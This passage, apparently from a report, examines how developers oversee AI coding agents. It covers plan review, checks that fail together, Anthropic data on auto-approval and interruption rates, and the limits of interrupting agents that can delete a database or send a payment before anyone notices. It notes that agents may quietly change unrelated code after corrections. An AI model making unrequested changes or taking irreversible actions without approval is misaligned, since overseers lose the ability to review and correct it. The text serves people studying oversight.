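Participants talked most about review and rarely monitored an agent as it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Some found that redirecting an agent halfway through didn't work, so they stopped it and started again with a better prompt. They also had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. This gave them a reason to put effort into the plan, which takes little work to correct.

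Larger-scale data also support the view that people concentrate on plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. An AI classified the decisions from the session records.

But some of the developers' shortcuts combine checks that can fail together. Several participants treated a good plan as evidence of good code. If the plan for the retry loop is "try up to three times", with no mention of a payment label, code that follows it can still charge customers twice. One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but their agreement is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

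Experience also changes how people oversee an agent. Anthropic's autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

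This is plausible, but the figures don't show that these users catch more harm. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Turns without approval prompts may also run longer, leaving more time to interrupt. In Anthropic's analysis of why people interrupt, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

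Interrupting also works only if the harm takes long enough for someone to notice and react. An agent can delete a database or send a payment before anyone notices, so those actions still need approval first. There may be few enough of them to make this practical. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. However, someone would have to identify these actions reliably before an overseer could review only them.
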